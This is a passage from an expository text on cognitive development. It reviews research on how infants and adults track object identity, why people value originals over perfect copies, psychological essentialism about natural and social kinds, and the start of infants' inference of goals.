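The kind and two-system accounts also differ on which labels should help infants. On the kind account, a label should help only if it names a lasting kind, such as "cup", while on the two-system account, a label for any categorical difference should help, even a temporary one, because the difference only has to distinguish the two records.

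Lin and colleagues tested this with 96 fourteen-month-olds and two cylinders that differed only in colour and pattern. Infants of this age normally treat such objects as the same kind and fail to notice when one is missing. A hand first placed one cylinder on a base, then placed a base on the other cylinder. One cylinder had now been on top and the other underneath, but they were still the same kind of thing. The cylinders then came out one at a time from behind a screen, which dropped to show only one.

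These infants looked for 24.2 seconds, compared with 14.8 seconds for infants who had seen the same cylinder on both sides. In the control condition, where both cylinders had played the same role or none, the corresponding times were 18.4 and 21.5 seconds, which did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, 96 nine-month-olds passed the test with a block and a cylinder after seeing a row of three blocks and a row of three cylinders. Xu and Carey had argued in 2000 that rows like these are too limited to teach infants a kind.

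| Account | Two similar cups hidden, then an empty stage | Similar objects with different past roles |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Surprise | Failure |
| Mapping | Surprise | No clear prediction |
| Two-system | No surprise | Success |
| What infants did | No surprise | Success |

The two-system account predicted both results. However, its supporters ran the experiments, and Baillargeon's laboratory has been at the centre of disputes over whether findings on infants' understanding of false belief replicate. The samples were at least much larger than usual for infant research, with 24 infants in each comparison group. Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020), in *Why Not Just Features*, instead propose a feature-based explanation of the infants' failures. Such an explanation must also account for the two-screen experiment, in which the objects had identical features and infants still expected two.

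Infants can represent only a few hidden objects at once. *Crossing the Boundary* describes experiments in which infants of 10 to 12 months watched someone put crackers into two containers and then crawled to one. They reliably chose three crackers over one, but chose at random between four and one. Here a hidden variable affects what infants want as well as where they look. The container with more crackers also holds more food, so the choice alone does not show whether infants were tracking the number of crackers or the total amount of food.

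### Which boat is the original?

Adults also rely on paths when they follow objects. If shapes flash in alternating positions fast enough to seem to move, adults may see a red square turn into a green circle because this requires less movement than if each shape kept its appearance. But adults don't rely on path alone. A car being crushed into a lump of metal follows an unbroken path, yet at some point people say the car no longer exists.

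Lance Rips, Sergey Blok and George Newman proposed a more general rule. In Newman, Blok and Rips (2006), in *Beliefs in afterlife as a by-product of persistence judgments*, they argue that people track an object's identity through its causal history. Rips describes the rule in the Association for Psychological Science's *Straat Science* as two comparisons. Let c(x) be how closely a later object x is causally connected to the original, and let t be the least closeness that people will accept. Then x is the original if

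c(x) ≥ t, and c(x) > c(y) for every rival y.

Suppose the owner of the watch has had every part replaced, and the jeweller has built a second watch from the old parts. If the repaired watch scores 0.7, the rebuilt one 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the repaired watch is his grandfather's. If the repaired watch is then destroyed, the rebuilt one is the only candidate left and becomes his grandfather's, though nothing about it has changed. The rule describes how people judge identity, so it may be right even if this seems an odd way for identity to work. *Sortal concepts and causal continuity* (2007), a comment on the model, discusses the role of sortals, which also seem necessary to explain the case of the crushed car.

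The watch is a version of the Ship of Theseus. Plutarch described a ship whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one, and Thomas Hobbes added a second ship built from the old planks. In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2020) asked 2,722 people, in 17 languages, about a modern version. John built a rowboat called Drifter thirty years ago and has since replaced every plank. Last month he built another boat from the old planks. Two of his friends want to borrow Drifter and disagree about which boat it is. Of the 2,426 people who passed a comprehension check, 64% said Drifter was the repaired boat.

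The paper gives percentages for only a few places, but its test statistics let us calculate most of the others. If a share p of N people choose the more popular boat, the statistic for a difference from an even split is χ² = N(2p − 1)². Solving for p gives the following shares. Germany is missing because its published statistic does not fit its sample size.

| Sample | Chose the repaired boat |
|---|---|
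| Italy | 82% |
| Israel (students) | 80% |
| Mainland China, Switzerland | 73% |
| Brazil, Iran, Japan, United States | 70% |
| Portugal, South Korea | 69% |
| India, Mexico | 64% |
| Hong Kong | 62% |
| France | 61% |
| Bulgaria, Lithuania | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 57% |
| Indonesia, Mongolia, Spain | about 50% |
| Israel (Bedouin) | 37% |
| Colombia (Nasa) | 29% |

Rose and colleagues conclude that people everywhere use two criteria, continuity of form and continuity of matter, but weigh them differently. Bedouin and Nasa participants, who live in more traditional societies, gave more weight to the original planks. This fits an earlier finding that speakers of Yucatec Maya classify objects by material, while English speakers classify them by shape. But the sample included only 38 Bedouin and 56 Nasa, and the Bedouin result does not differ significantly from an even split.

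People were equally sure whichever answer they gave, with an average certainty of 79%. Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues object in *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* that the study does not show that people find the case puzzling. Dranseika summarises the objection in *Two Ships of Theseus*, saying the data show that readers disagree with one another, not that any reader feels torn. Some readers' concept of "same boat" may be based on parts, and others' on history. The study also did not offer "both" or "neither" as answers, and it did not vary the boat's purpose. A reviewer suggested that the planned outing might have influenced the answers, since the friends need a boat that works and one of them calls the new planks normal maintenance.

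As long as the owner's watch keeps its parts and stays in the drawer, it is the same watch whether he judges by path, parts or purpose, and he needs little more than a four-month-old's idea of a body that persists unseen. That idea is the earliest part of the variable to develop, though Xu and Carey recruited all their infants around Boston, so their study cannot show that infants everywhere share it. Infants begin using kinds such as "cup" to count objects later, at around a year, and researchers still dispute why it helps. If the jeweller replaces every part, whether the owner's wish to keep "the same watch" is met depends on how he weighs matter against history, and even people from the same country disagree about that.

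## Why people prefer an original to a perfect copy

The boat puzzle is hard to interpret because the two boats differ in several ways, including their planks, condition and histories. A perfect copy matches the original in everything people can see, touch or measure and differs only in its past, so anyone who still prefers the original must value something hidden. Because no one can make such copies, psychologists have used stories about them and have tricked children into believing they had made one.

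### The copying machine

In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children a scientific-looking machine that seemed to copy anything put inside it. The machine was really a conjuror's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in a matching object, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*.

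In one study, children aged three to six were less willing to accept a copy of an attachment object, such as a blanket or soft toy they took to bed every night, than a copy of a toy they merely liked. A quarter of them refused to let the researchers copy the attachment object at all, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

In the other study, the researchers put a metal goblet in the machine. They told some six-year-olds that it was special because it was made of silver, and others that it was special because it had once belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. The first group valued the copy as highly as the original, but children in the second group often valued the original more.

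The children did not mind a copy of the silver goblet, even though it was a different object, so numerical identity alone cannot explain why they preferred the Queen's original. They valued the Queen's goblet for its history. Only the cup she had owned could have that history, so the children had to keep track of which goblet was which to know which one had it.

If the children doubted that the copies were perfect, they should have valued the copied silver less too. But a child might overlook a small flaw in an ordinary toy and still worry about one in a blanket. *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion* (Gelman and Echelbarger, 2019) quotes a parenting website's advice to buy a spare and switch the two from time to time, or the child will notice that the spare smells and feels different. Familiarity could also explain the attachment to the blanket. Neither explanation works for the Queen's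 goblet, which the children had never handled. The children may have thought the Queen's goblet would sell for more, but nobody keeps an old blanket for its resale value. None of these objections explains both results, though separate objections might explain each.

### Whose object it is

A toy can also be special because it is mine. Hartley and Bird (2022) point out in *Exploring the Influence of Object Similarity and Desirability on Children's Ownership Identification* that ownership is invisible, so a child has to keep track of which object belongs to whom. In *Tracking the actions and possessions of agents*, Gelman, Noles and Stilwell (2014) showed three-year-olds and adults sets of objects and told them that one object in each set either belonged to them or had a particular label. The researchers then moved the objects and asked about them, immediately and after a delay. Adults kept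 track of the right object in every condition, while children did so better when it was theirs than when it had a label.

Giving a child a toy at random separates the effect of ownership from that of a shared past. *Mine is better than yours* (2018) used this method and then offered children a trade. Typically developing children usually kept their toy, while autistic children often traded it, although both groups tracked who owned what very accurately. A child can evidently represent a hidden variable, in this case ownership, without preferring things because of it. Findings are mixed on whether preschoolers generally prefer their own ordinary possessions, but studies consistently find that children prefer their attachment objects.

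Children may also know that a preference for an original is personal. In *Young children's preference for unique owned objects*, Gelman and Davidson (2016) had 36 three-year-olds choose between toys. According to a summary in *Developing Hierarchical Schemas and Building Schema Chains Through Practice Play Behavior*, the children mostly chose their own toy for themselves but an identical or new toy for the experimenter. If they had thought their own toy was simply better, they might have chosen it for her too. But they may just have wanted to keep it.

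Ownership also affects what children think people may do. *Identical but not interchangeable* (2016) reports three experiments with 312 preschoolers in which one character takes another's property. The children said the victim could take back her own object, but not an identical one that belonged to the thief. The two objects are equally useful to her, so this judgement depends more directly on numerical identity than a preference for a blanket does.

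Attachments to objects form mainly before the age of three, according to *Attachment to inanimate objects and early childcare*, a study of twins. By four or five, children use an object's past to decide what it "knows". Gelman and Echelbarger describe an experiment in which each child drew a picture with only one of two identical Winnie-the-Pooh dolls in the room. The children said the absent doll did not know what they had drawn.

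Children may care at first about where their own things have been, and later about where famous people's possessions have been too. The copying-machine studies cannot establish this, because the six-year-olds who judged the goblet had to know who the Queen was and why anyone would care. Younger children might have failed because they didn't know this, even if they already cared about where things had been.

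### Touch and resale

Many adults will pay a great deal for a celebrity's old sweater. In *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011) compared three explanations. Buyers might value the sweater because it reminds them of the celebrity, because it might sell for more later, or because they believe the celebrity's touch left some remnant of the celebrity in it. Psychologists call this last belief contagion.

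To separate the effect of touch from that of resale value, the researchers asked people how willing they would be to buy a sweater owned by a famous person they either liked or despised. ScienceBlog's *George Clooney or Saddam Hussein?* describes two variations, one in which the sweater had been sterilised and one in which the buyer could not resell it. Participants also rated how pleasant the sweater would be to wear, which should not depend on its price.

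*Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, by Chan, Jin and colleagues, reports how physical contact and resale prospects affected people's willingness to buy a celebrity's sweater. When the celebrity was well liked, emphasizing contact raised willingness to buy by 0.32 points on the rating scale, while reducing contact lowered it by 1.58. Resale prospects also affected willingness to buy, but explained about half as much of the variation as contact did (7% against 14%). Contact changed how pleasant people expected the sweater to be, and resale prospects did not. Buyers who thought only about the resale price would not show this pattern.

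When a sweater had belonged to a despised celebrity, people's willingness to buy it depended strongly on its resale prospects. Removing the celebrity's contact with the sweater made it more pleasant to imagine wearing, but did not significantly change willingness to buy it (p = 0.10). People might buy a hated dictator's sweater to resell it, even if they wouldn't want to wear it.

Chan and colleagues knew of no published direct replication of the 2011 study and proposed to run one with 1,200 people. Chambers accepted their plan before they had collected any data (*Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*, 2025).

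Real sales provide some support for the role of physical contact. Newman and Bloom (2014), in *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions*, found that bidders at three auctions paid more for objects they thought the celebrity had touched more. Smithsonian Magazine notes that this was not true of items that sold for over $10,000, mostly jewellery. Bidders may have cared more about the stones, or treated the jewellery as an investment. Frequently handled objects also differ from rarely handled ones in other ways, so the auctions cannot isolate the effect of contact as the sweater experiment can.

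*Transforming Celebrity Objects* reports experiments on how much people valued a celebrity's possession after someone had changed its parts or material. The possession kept its extra value only if the finished object contained material the celebrity had touched. If people believe the celebrity leaves a remnant in the object, they seem to think of it as a residue that stays where it was left, rather than a germ that can spread to new parts. If the same is true of the grandfather's watch, a jeweller who replaces every part he touched removes what the owner values, even if everyone agrees that it is still the same watch.

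Touch cannot explain every case, however. Chan and colleagues cite the Beatles' White Album, which had about three million original copies. Those with low serial numbers sell for more, although the band probably never handled them. Buyers may value an object's closeness to its origin even if its creator never touched it.

### The maker's act

People may value an original painting both for the artist's creative performance in making it and because the artist touched it. In *Art and authenticity* (2012), Newman and Bloom tested both ideas in five experiments. Participants read about an original and its duplicate, and the researchers varied the type of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and how each came to exist. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, both the performance and the artist's touch contribute to the value people place on an original.

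Who made a painting may even affect whether people count a copy as the same work. Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions* describes a study in which people were more likely to say that a duplicate was not the same painting if the artist had painted the original himself. Some explained that he had put his heart and soul into it. This suggests that people don't simply decide whether two works are the same and then value them accordingly, because the history they care about also shapes their judgement of identity.

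Rarity is another possible explanation, since an original is often the only one. *The Vanity of Small Differences*, a philosophical paper, distinguishes rarity from an artwork's causal history. The goblet experiment with children also separates the two. The machine made one copy of the silver goblet and one of the Queen's, but the children valued only the Queen's goblet more than its copy.

Another rival account is that people value the human expression in an object. In *The Mind in the Object*, researchers varied whether objects were handmade or machine-made, and whether the message in them came from a person or from software. They found that people valued human expression in symbolic objects but not in functional or decorative ones, and report that touch, scarcity and creative performance could not explain this. So "authenticity" probably covers several hidden variables, and an object may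 have one but lack another.

### Americans and Indians

In *Individualism and the Extended-Self* (2014), Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues tested whether these preferences depend on culture. They asked roughly 240 American and Indian adults to imagine that physicists had built a perfect copying machine. Each participant considered either a famous artist's painting, a sweater that had belonged to President John F. Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. They learned the original's market price, estimated what the original and the copy were worth, and said how much they would like to own each and whether each belonged in a museum. The researchers averaged the answers into a score out of 100.

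| Object | Americans: original / copy | Gap | Indians: original / copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 76 / 39 | 37 | 70 / 57 | 13 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 79 / 29 | 50 | 60 / 49 | 11 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 / 44 | 40 | 73 / 45 | 28 |
| Moon rock | 80 / 49 | 31 | 76 / 44 | 32 |

Both groups valued the original bone and rock much more than the copies, and the gaps did not differ significantly between countries. The gaps for the painting and the sweater were significantly smaller among Indians, whose gap for the sweater was not significantly different from zero.

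Indians might have cared less about Kennedy, so the researchers ran the experiment again with 609 new participants, who imagined a sweater belonging to their own favourite living celebrity. All the originals now had the same price. This time Indians valued the original sweater above its copy, but the gap was still smaller than among Americans. A dollar also buys more in India, but that should have affected how they valued the moon rock too.

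Gjersoe and colleagues conclude that people in individualist cultures place more value on objects connected with particular persons. They doubt that Indians believe less in contagion, because earlier studies found that Indian adults and Hindu Indian children worry more about contamination than Americans do. But they did not measure how individualist their participants were, and the two countries differ in many other ways. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that people in both countries value an object's history but differ in how much they value its connection to a person.

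### Cohen's defence of existing things

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of preference for originals in his essay *Rescuing Conservatism*. He argued that valuing a thing gives us a reason to keep that particular thing. He thought it was a mistake to treat valuable things as mattering only because of the amount of value they contain, since we should then be willing to destroy any of them for a slightly better replacement.

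Cohen's view can be written as a rule for when to replace something. Suppose an existing thing has value v and its replacement would have value w. Someone who only wants to maximize value replaces it whenever w > v. Cohen's conservative replaces it only if w > v + k, where k is some positive amount. Cohen allowed that a large enough improvement could justify the loss, so k is finite. With a perfect copy, w equals v, so the first person does not care which one survives, while Cohen's conservative wants to keep the original.

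Cohen distinguished this from personal value, which a thing has because of someone's relationship with it. His example was an eraser that he had used for most of his career and would not have exchanged for a better one. The child's blanket has the same kind of value. He thought a fine old building can deserve to be protected even by people who have no personal connection to it.

The experiments show that attachment to particular things is common and begins early, but they mostly concern things with special owners, makers or places. To test Cohen's broader claim, researchers would need to ask whether people would let someone destroy a valuable object with no such history and replace it with an equally good one. The silver goblet comes closest, and the children valued its copy just as highly. However, they only compared the two goblets, and nobody proposed destroying the original.

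The data matter more for judging whether a given preference rests on a mistake. A buyer who wants a sweater because he thinks part of its owner remains in the wool may want something that does not exist, like a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Someone who wants the rock that actually came from the Moon is not making this mistake, since the rock's origin is a fact. Cohen's argument doesn't depend on part of a person remaining in an object either, because it applies to an existing valuable thing whether or not anyone famous ever touched it.

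## Hidden essences in natural and social kinds

Some buyers of a celebrity's sweater seem to think that something of its owner remains in the wool. People hold a similar belief about kinds such as tigers, gold or girls. They think every member has an inner nature that makes it what it is and causes its visible features. Psychologists call this belief psychological essentialism. The term describes how people think, whether or not such natures exist.

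In *Psychological essentialism*, Medin and Ortony (1989) proposed that people have a mental placeholder for this inner nature without knowing what it is. Most people who can recognise a tiger cannot explain what makes it one. As Rakoczy and Cacchione (2017) put it, they leave the question to zoologists or to future research. The essence is therefore an unusual hidden variable, because people know that it is inside the tiger and causes the stripes, but cannot say what it is.

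### Four beliefs that can come apart

Essentialism combines several beliefs:

- Sharp boundaries: an animal is a cat or a dog, whatever anyone decides to call it.
- Fixed membership: a raccoon stays a raccoon, however it comes to look.
- Inborn potential: a rabbit raised by monkeys will still hop.
- Hidden causes: something inside birds gives them wings and feathers.

Gelman's review *Childhood Essentialism* (2025) compares five published lists of the beliefs that make up essentialism, which range from four to eleven items. People essentialise some categories without holding all of these beliefs about them. For example, they know that adolescents grow up, that some cousins are closer than others, and that gold is not born. Six- to eight-year-olds who learn that a trait is inborn do not conclude that it cannot change.

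A category can also have sharp boundaries without a hidden essence. *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects* (Asplin, 1998) describes an experiment in which people rated how well examples fit a category, from 1 (very good) to 7 (very poor). As examples of odd numbers, 3 got an average rating of 1.6 and 447 got 3.7. But everyone thought it made no sense to ask to what degree 447 is an odd number, whereas 57% thought it made sense to ask to what degree a coconut is a fruit. Odd numbers have sharp boundaries because of a definition that people know. A test of one component of essentialism, such as sharp boundaries, is therefore weak evidence for the others.

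### A raccoon that looks like a skunk

In experiments published in 1989, Frank Keil tested whether children think membership in a kind is fixed. He told them about a raccoon that someone altered step by step until it was black with a white stripe and had implanted glands that made it smell like a skunk, then asked whether it was a raccoon or a skunk. This is a dissociation test, because the animal's appearance changes while its origin and most of its insides stay the same. In other stories, someone turned one artefact into another, such as a tire into a shoe.

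In a guide to the method from JoVE, which publishes videos of experiments, researchers score an answer 3 if the child says the animal is still a raccoon, 2 if the child is unsure or describes a hybrid, and 1 if the child says it is now a skunk. They then compare average scores instead of percentages.

In Keil's study, children of all ages thought the artefacts had changed. Kindergarteners tended to think the animal had changed too, while fourth-graders said it was still a raccoon.

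The younger children did not judge by appearance alone. According to Gelman, by four or five children deny that a porcupine made to look like a cactus has become one, and say that a tiger without stripes is still a tiger. They seem to understand that an animal cannot become a plant, or stop being the kind of animal it is by losing a feature, before they understand that one mammal cannot become another.

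Gelman says children begin to deny that the raccoon has become a skunk at seven or eight, but Asplin's results suggest a later age. Asplin told similar stories to 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults. The seven-year-olds usually said that everything had changed, while the older groups often said that the animals and plants had not. The groups are too small to settle the exact age.

Asplin also asked what the altered animal's babies would look like. Some participants thought that the animal had become a different kind but that its babies would look like the original, so they believed in inborn potential but not in fixed membership. She also included animals that few participants would have known, such as the hoatzin, a bird that climbs trees with its wings. In the story, surgeons made it look like a goose. Participants answered the same way for unfamiliar animals as for familiar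 ones, so they were probably applying a general rule about living things.

### Insides and adoption

Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman (1991) told preschool children about newborn animals raised by another species. In one story, goats adopt a kangaroo, and the child decides whether it will be good at hopping or climbing. According to *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, preschoolers consistently chose hopping. In another story, a rabbit grows up among monkeys and never sees another rabbit, and children of four or five expect it to prefer carrots to a banana. In both stories, the children's answers follow the animal's ancestry rather than its upbringing.

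However, the children may have reached those answers without any idea of a hidden nature. The researcher calls the animal a rabbit, and a child who knows that rabbits like carrots can answer from that alone.

Gelman and Wellman also asked what would happen if someone took out everything inside a dog. Children said it would no longer be a dog and could no longer bark or eat dog food. They may have said it couldn't bark only because they knew it would be dead. Their claim that it would no longer be a dog is better evidence, because most people call a dead dog a dog.

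Transplant stories are a more direct test of whether children think something inside the body causes behavior. *Young Children's Inductive Inferences Within Animals* describes research in which many four- and five-year-olds expected the recipient of a heart to behave like the donor, even when the donor was a pig and the recipient a monkey. Gelman reports a milder form of this belief in six- and seven-year-olds, who think a child with a pig's heart would be slightly more likely to enjoy rolling in mud.

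Infants also treat the insides of living things as special. *Infants' Agent Individuation* (Taborda Osorio, 2015) describes two earlier findings. Eight-month-olds look longer when a furry object that moves by itself turns out to be hollow. Fourteen-month-olds associate how an object moves with the colour of a part inside it rather than a part outside, but only if the object moves by itself.

Taborda Osorio then tested whether infants use what is inside objects to work out how many there are. He showed 13-month-olds transparent balls, each with a coloured cube inside and paint on its surface. In one experiment, the balls had eyes and the experimenter moved them with a hidden magnet, so they seemed to move by themselves. In the other, they had no eyes and the experimenter moved them by hand. Infants watched two balls go into a box, one after the other, and took one out. The experimenter secretly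 held the second ball out of reach and measured how long the infants searched for it, as in the earlier test with a toy telephone and a toy book.

| Balls | What differed | Search with one ball left | Search with box empty | Infants who searched longer for a missing ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelike | Insides | 4.03 s | 2.05 s | 16 of 16 |
| Lifelike | Outsides | 2.16 s | 1.54 s | 10 of 16 |
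| Lifeless | Insides | 1.85 s | 1.69 s | 10 of 16 |
| Lifeless | Outsides | 2.45 s | 1.81 s | 13 of 16 |

The result for lifelike balls with different insides is striking for such a small sample. The opposite pattern for lifeless balls is less certain, because the interaction between what differed and whether a ball remained was not significant (p = 0.67). The infants could also see the cubes through the plastic, so they did not have to infer anything hidden. They did give an inner feature more weight than an outer one, which may be a step towards essentialism.

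### What societies share and where they differ

Gelman reports that children essentialise animals before they start school, in many industrial and non-industrial societies, which suggests that essentialism doesn't come from school science. When Paulo Sousa, Scott Atran and Douglas Medin (2002) told people in Brazil stories about adopted animals, they also expected the young animal to take after its birth parents.

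Societies differ much more over which groups of people they essentialise. Rita Astuti, Gregg Solomon and Susan Carey (2004) studied the Vezo of Madagascar, whose adults think a person's group depends on what that person does and believes. Vezo children nevertheless tended to treat the difference between Vezo and Karany, a group of South Asian descent, as inborn, though they usually did not see the difference between Vezo and their neighbours the Masikoro this way. The children could not have copied this belief from the adults, who did not hold it, but they also did not apply it to every group they could name.

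Gelman's review covers many other comparisons:

| Place | Who took part | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Israel | Children | Race essentialism rose with age in the United States and fell in Israel |
| Massachusetts and Hawaii | Ages 4 to 11 | Race essentialism rose with age only in Massachusetts |
| Northern Ireland | Ages 8 to 10 | Children essentialised religion, mostly those at segregated schools |
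| Chile | Kindergarteners | Only richer children consistently called poverty inherited and unchanging |
| India | Adults | High-caste Brahmins essentialised caste more than low-caste Dalits |

People may also agree that a nature is inborn but disagree about what carries it. Native American children from the Menominee community, aged 4 to 10, were more likely than children in three non-Native communities to say that blood carries it. In a 2025 comparison of children aged 3 to 6, American children increasingly described features as inborn and stable as they got older, while Chinese children increasingly described members of a category as alike.

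Children's essentialism also varies with their own family background. Peretz-Lange and Kaebnick (2025) asked children aged four to eight whether an adopted child would resemble its birth parents or its adoptive parents in traits such as hair colour, language and intelligence. Children who were neither adopted nor donor-conceived were three times as likely to give essentialist answers as those who were. Essentialism rose with age in the first group and fell with age among adopted and donor-conceived children. The study does not show whether these children had noticed something about their own lives, learned from their parents, or preferred an answer that suited their family.

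Essentialism about animals varies too. Five- and six-year-olds who had learned a second language after the age of three were, unsurprisingly, less likely than other children to think that a person's language is inborn. They were also less essentialist about animals, and about half consistently expected an adopted animal to take after its adoptive parents.

Beliefs about gender seem harder to change. Transgender children, like their siblings and other children, predicted that a girl raised entirely among males would still prefer dresses and dolls.

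### How sentences pass essentialism on

Parents rarely tell their children that a group has a hidden nature, so children may pick up the idea less directly, perhaps from generic sentences. A generic sentence, such as "birds lay eggs", makes a claim about a kind as a whole and can be true despite exceptions such as male birds.

To test the effect of generic sentences, Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012), in *Cultural transmission of social essentialism*, invented a group called Zarpies, whose members differed in race, age and sex. Four-year-olds and adults looked through a picture book about Zarpies. Some heard generics, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", while others heard the same fact about one individual. Those who heard generics were more likely to treat being a Zarpie as inborn and lasting. In a separate experiment, the researchers led some parents to hold essentialist beliefs about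 Zarpies, and these parents used more generics when talking to their children about the group.

Because nobody had heard of Zarpies, earlier stereotypes cannot explain these results. The experiments tested separately whether hearing generics leads to essentialist beliefs and whether essentialist beliefs lead people to use generics. *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping* examined conversations between 192 parents and their children, aged three to five. Children whose parents used more generics about gender held more essentialist beliefs, even when the generics contradicted stereotypes. A parent who says that girls are great at building things may still teach a child that girls are a special kind of person. But this was a correlation, and essentialist parents may influence their children in other ways.

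Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, question whether generics suggest an essence at all. They taught 240 American children, aged four to nine, about an invented group using generic statements about either biological or cultural traits. The children always concluded that the traits were not accidental. But four- and five-year-olds thought that members acquired them through socialization, while older children inferred either an essence or socialization, depending on the traits. Children may learn from generics only that a pattern has a cause, and have to work out the cause themselves.

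### Do people need essences?

The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in *The Essentialist Aspect of Naive Theories* (2000) that the evidence requires only a belief in causal laws. The two accounts of the raccoon are:

Essentialism: being a raccoon → hidden nature → ringed tail, raccoon babies

Strevens: being a raccoon → ringed tail; being a raccoon → raccoon babies

On Strevens's account, a child believes that something about being a raccoon causes each of these effects, but has no view on whether a single inner thing causes them all. Both accounts predict that the child will expect an adopted raccoon to grow a ringed tail, and both are consistent with the child thinking that surgery doesn't change an animal's kind.

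The tests about insides somewhat favour essentialism. Gelman quotes a child who said of snakes, "Inside they're the same." Strevens could accept that children have also learned that insides cause behaviour. The two sides would then disagree only about whether people think there is one shared cause or several.

*The Essence of Categories* (1998), a doctoral dissertation, compared categories in which one attribute caused most of the others with categories in which most attributes caused one. Both kinds produced essentialist classification, although the second had no common cause. The first kind, which resembles an essence, did not make the category easier to learn or new properties easier to generalise. Classifying things by one central feature is therefore poor evidence that a person believes in a single underlying cause.

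Water has an underlying structure that scientists know, but people are not always more willing to call a liquid water when they think it contains more H2O. In *Water Is Not H2O* (1994), Barbara Malt found that people thought tea contained a larger share of H2O than swamp water did, but counted only swamp water as a kind of water. A liquid's source, location and use also affected what they called it.

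Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe (2020) explain such findings by proposing that words like "water" have two senses, one based on a thing's deep structure and the other on its observable properties. A liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula is water in one sense but not the other, so the same person can accept both that it is water and that it is not. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (2025) finds that chemists and laypeople conceive of water differently, and argues that such flexibility is hard to reconcile with essentialism. This flexibility is a problem for the view that a hidden essence alone determines what people call water, but people could believe that water has a hidden nature and still use the word for other reasons.

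David Rose and Shaun Nichols accept that people believe in essences but disagree with most psychologists about what people take those essences to be. In *Teleological Essentialism* (2019), they used the standard tests, which are stories about changes to an animal's surface, insides and offspring. They concluded that people think of a thing's essence as its purpose, as if making honey is what makes something a bee.

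Eleonore Neufeld replied in *Against Teleological Essentialism* (2021) that people may treat a change in something's purpose as evidence of a change in its inner nature. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that something has altered a bee's inner nature. If 90% of altered bees and 2% of normal bees stop making honey, learning that the bee has stopped raises his estimate to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.019), or about 70%. He would then doubt that it is still a bee, even though he judges what it is only by its inner nature. Likewise, if scientists have changed a bee's insides and it still makes honey, he may conclude that they left the important part alone.

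The dispute therefore depends on whether readers accept that the story has fixed the inner nature, which is hard to ensure when they don't know what that nature is.

### What a value refers to when there is no essence

Suppose a man wants tigers to survive because he thinks each one contains an essence that makes it a tiger. Members of a species do not all share such a property, and Gelman notes that biologists distinguish species at the level of interbreeding populations. The man can still want the tiger population to survive, but he may have to change his mind about what that requires. If every tiger contained the complete essence, one healthy tiger in a zoo would be enough to preserve it, but a population needs enough tigers to breed.

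A wish for water is ambiguous, even though water has a real hidden structure. A thirsty person may care about what the liquid does for him, a chemist about its formula, and a pilgrim about whether it came from a holy spring. A dissociation test could show which of these matters to each person, for example by offering a liquid that quenches thirst just as well but has a different formula or source.

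Someone who wants to preserve the essence of his race in his grandchildren has a worse problem. Races have no such essence, so nothing could satisfy his wish. Gelman points out that there is as much biological variation within racial categories as between them. In one survey, most Americans agreed with the false statement that two people of the same race are always more genetically similar than two people of different races.

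He may also care about his community's language, customs and memories, which are real and which an adopted grandchild could carry on as well as a biological one. If he would be content with that, then these are what he valued, and he can keep them without the mistaken biology. If he would not, some of what he wants depends on an inner nature that does not exist, although he may also care about descent, which is real.

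The mistake is hard to notice because groups can come to differ when people treat them as different. Gelman's examples are clothing, hairstyles, styles of speech and physical separation, some chosen by the groups and others imposed on them. The differences then seem to confirm that the groups were distinct all along.

### Where essentialist belief does harm

Some of the evidence of harm is only correlational. Children who essentialise race more strongly, for example, tend to like Black children less. But in experiments, inducing essentialist beliefs about a group led children to develop more negative attitudes and share less with people outside their own group. In another experiment, researchers used generic sentences to teach children about an unfamiliar group, non-citizens. The children then needed less evidence to decide that someone belonged to the group, were more certain of their decisions,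 and ignored consequences for that person such as jail or deportation.

Labels can also discourage children. Children invited to "do science" persisted longer than those invited to "be scientists", perhaps because the second phrase suggests that scientists are a special kind of person. Essentialism about animals causes problems for education too, since people who underestimate variation within a species tend to misunderstand evolution.

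Essentialism can reduce prejudice, for example about body weight or same-sex attraction. Peretz-Lange (2021) argues that the effect depends on which other explanations the belief leads people to discount. People who think a poor group is poor by nature overlook the disadvantages it faces, while people who think gay people were born gay stop blaming them for a choice.

Whether essentialism predicts prejudice also depends on which essentialist beliefs a person holds. *When the Minority Thinks "Essentially" Like the Majority* reports that Black participants distinguished the belief that biology shapes white people's bodies from the belief that it shapes their behaviour, and that only the second belief predicted prejudice.

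## How infants work out an agent's goal from its actions

Other people's goals, like essences, can't be seen, but they change from moment to moment, so an observer has to keep inferring them from what people do. Someone who climbs a wall beside a locked gate clearly wants to get in, but the same climb is puzzling if the gate is open. Infants seem to make simple inferences of this kind in their first year. Researchers disagree about whether infants must act on goals of their own before they can make these inferences, and about whether infants like or dislike others because of the goals they infer.

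### The teleological stance

In the 1990s, the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that infants expect agents to reach their goals by the most efficient action that the circumstances allow. They called this way of interpreting behaviour the teleological stance. It links an action, a goal and the constraints on the agent, such as walls, so an observer who knows any two can infer the third:

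- From the goal and the constraints, the action: someone who wants a ball behind a wall will take the shortest way round.
- From the action and the constraints, the goal: someone who goes round a wall and stops at a ball probably wanted the ball.
- From the action and the goal, the constraints: if someone takes a detour to the ball, something is probably in the way.

The stance does not require any idea of beliefs or desires. An infant only has to represent the world as it is and the state that the action brings about. An infant who relies on the stance will therefore misinterpret an agent that acts on a false belief, for example by going round a wall that is no longer there.

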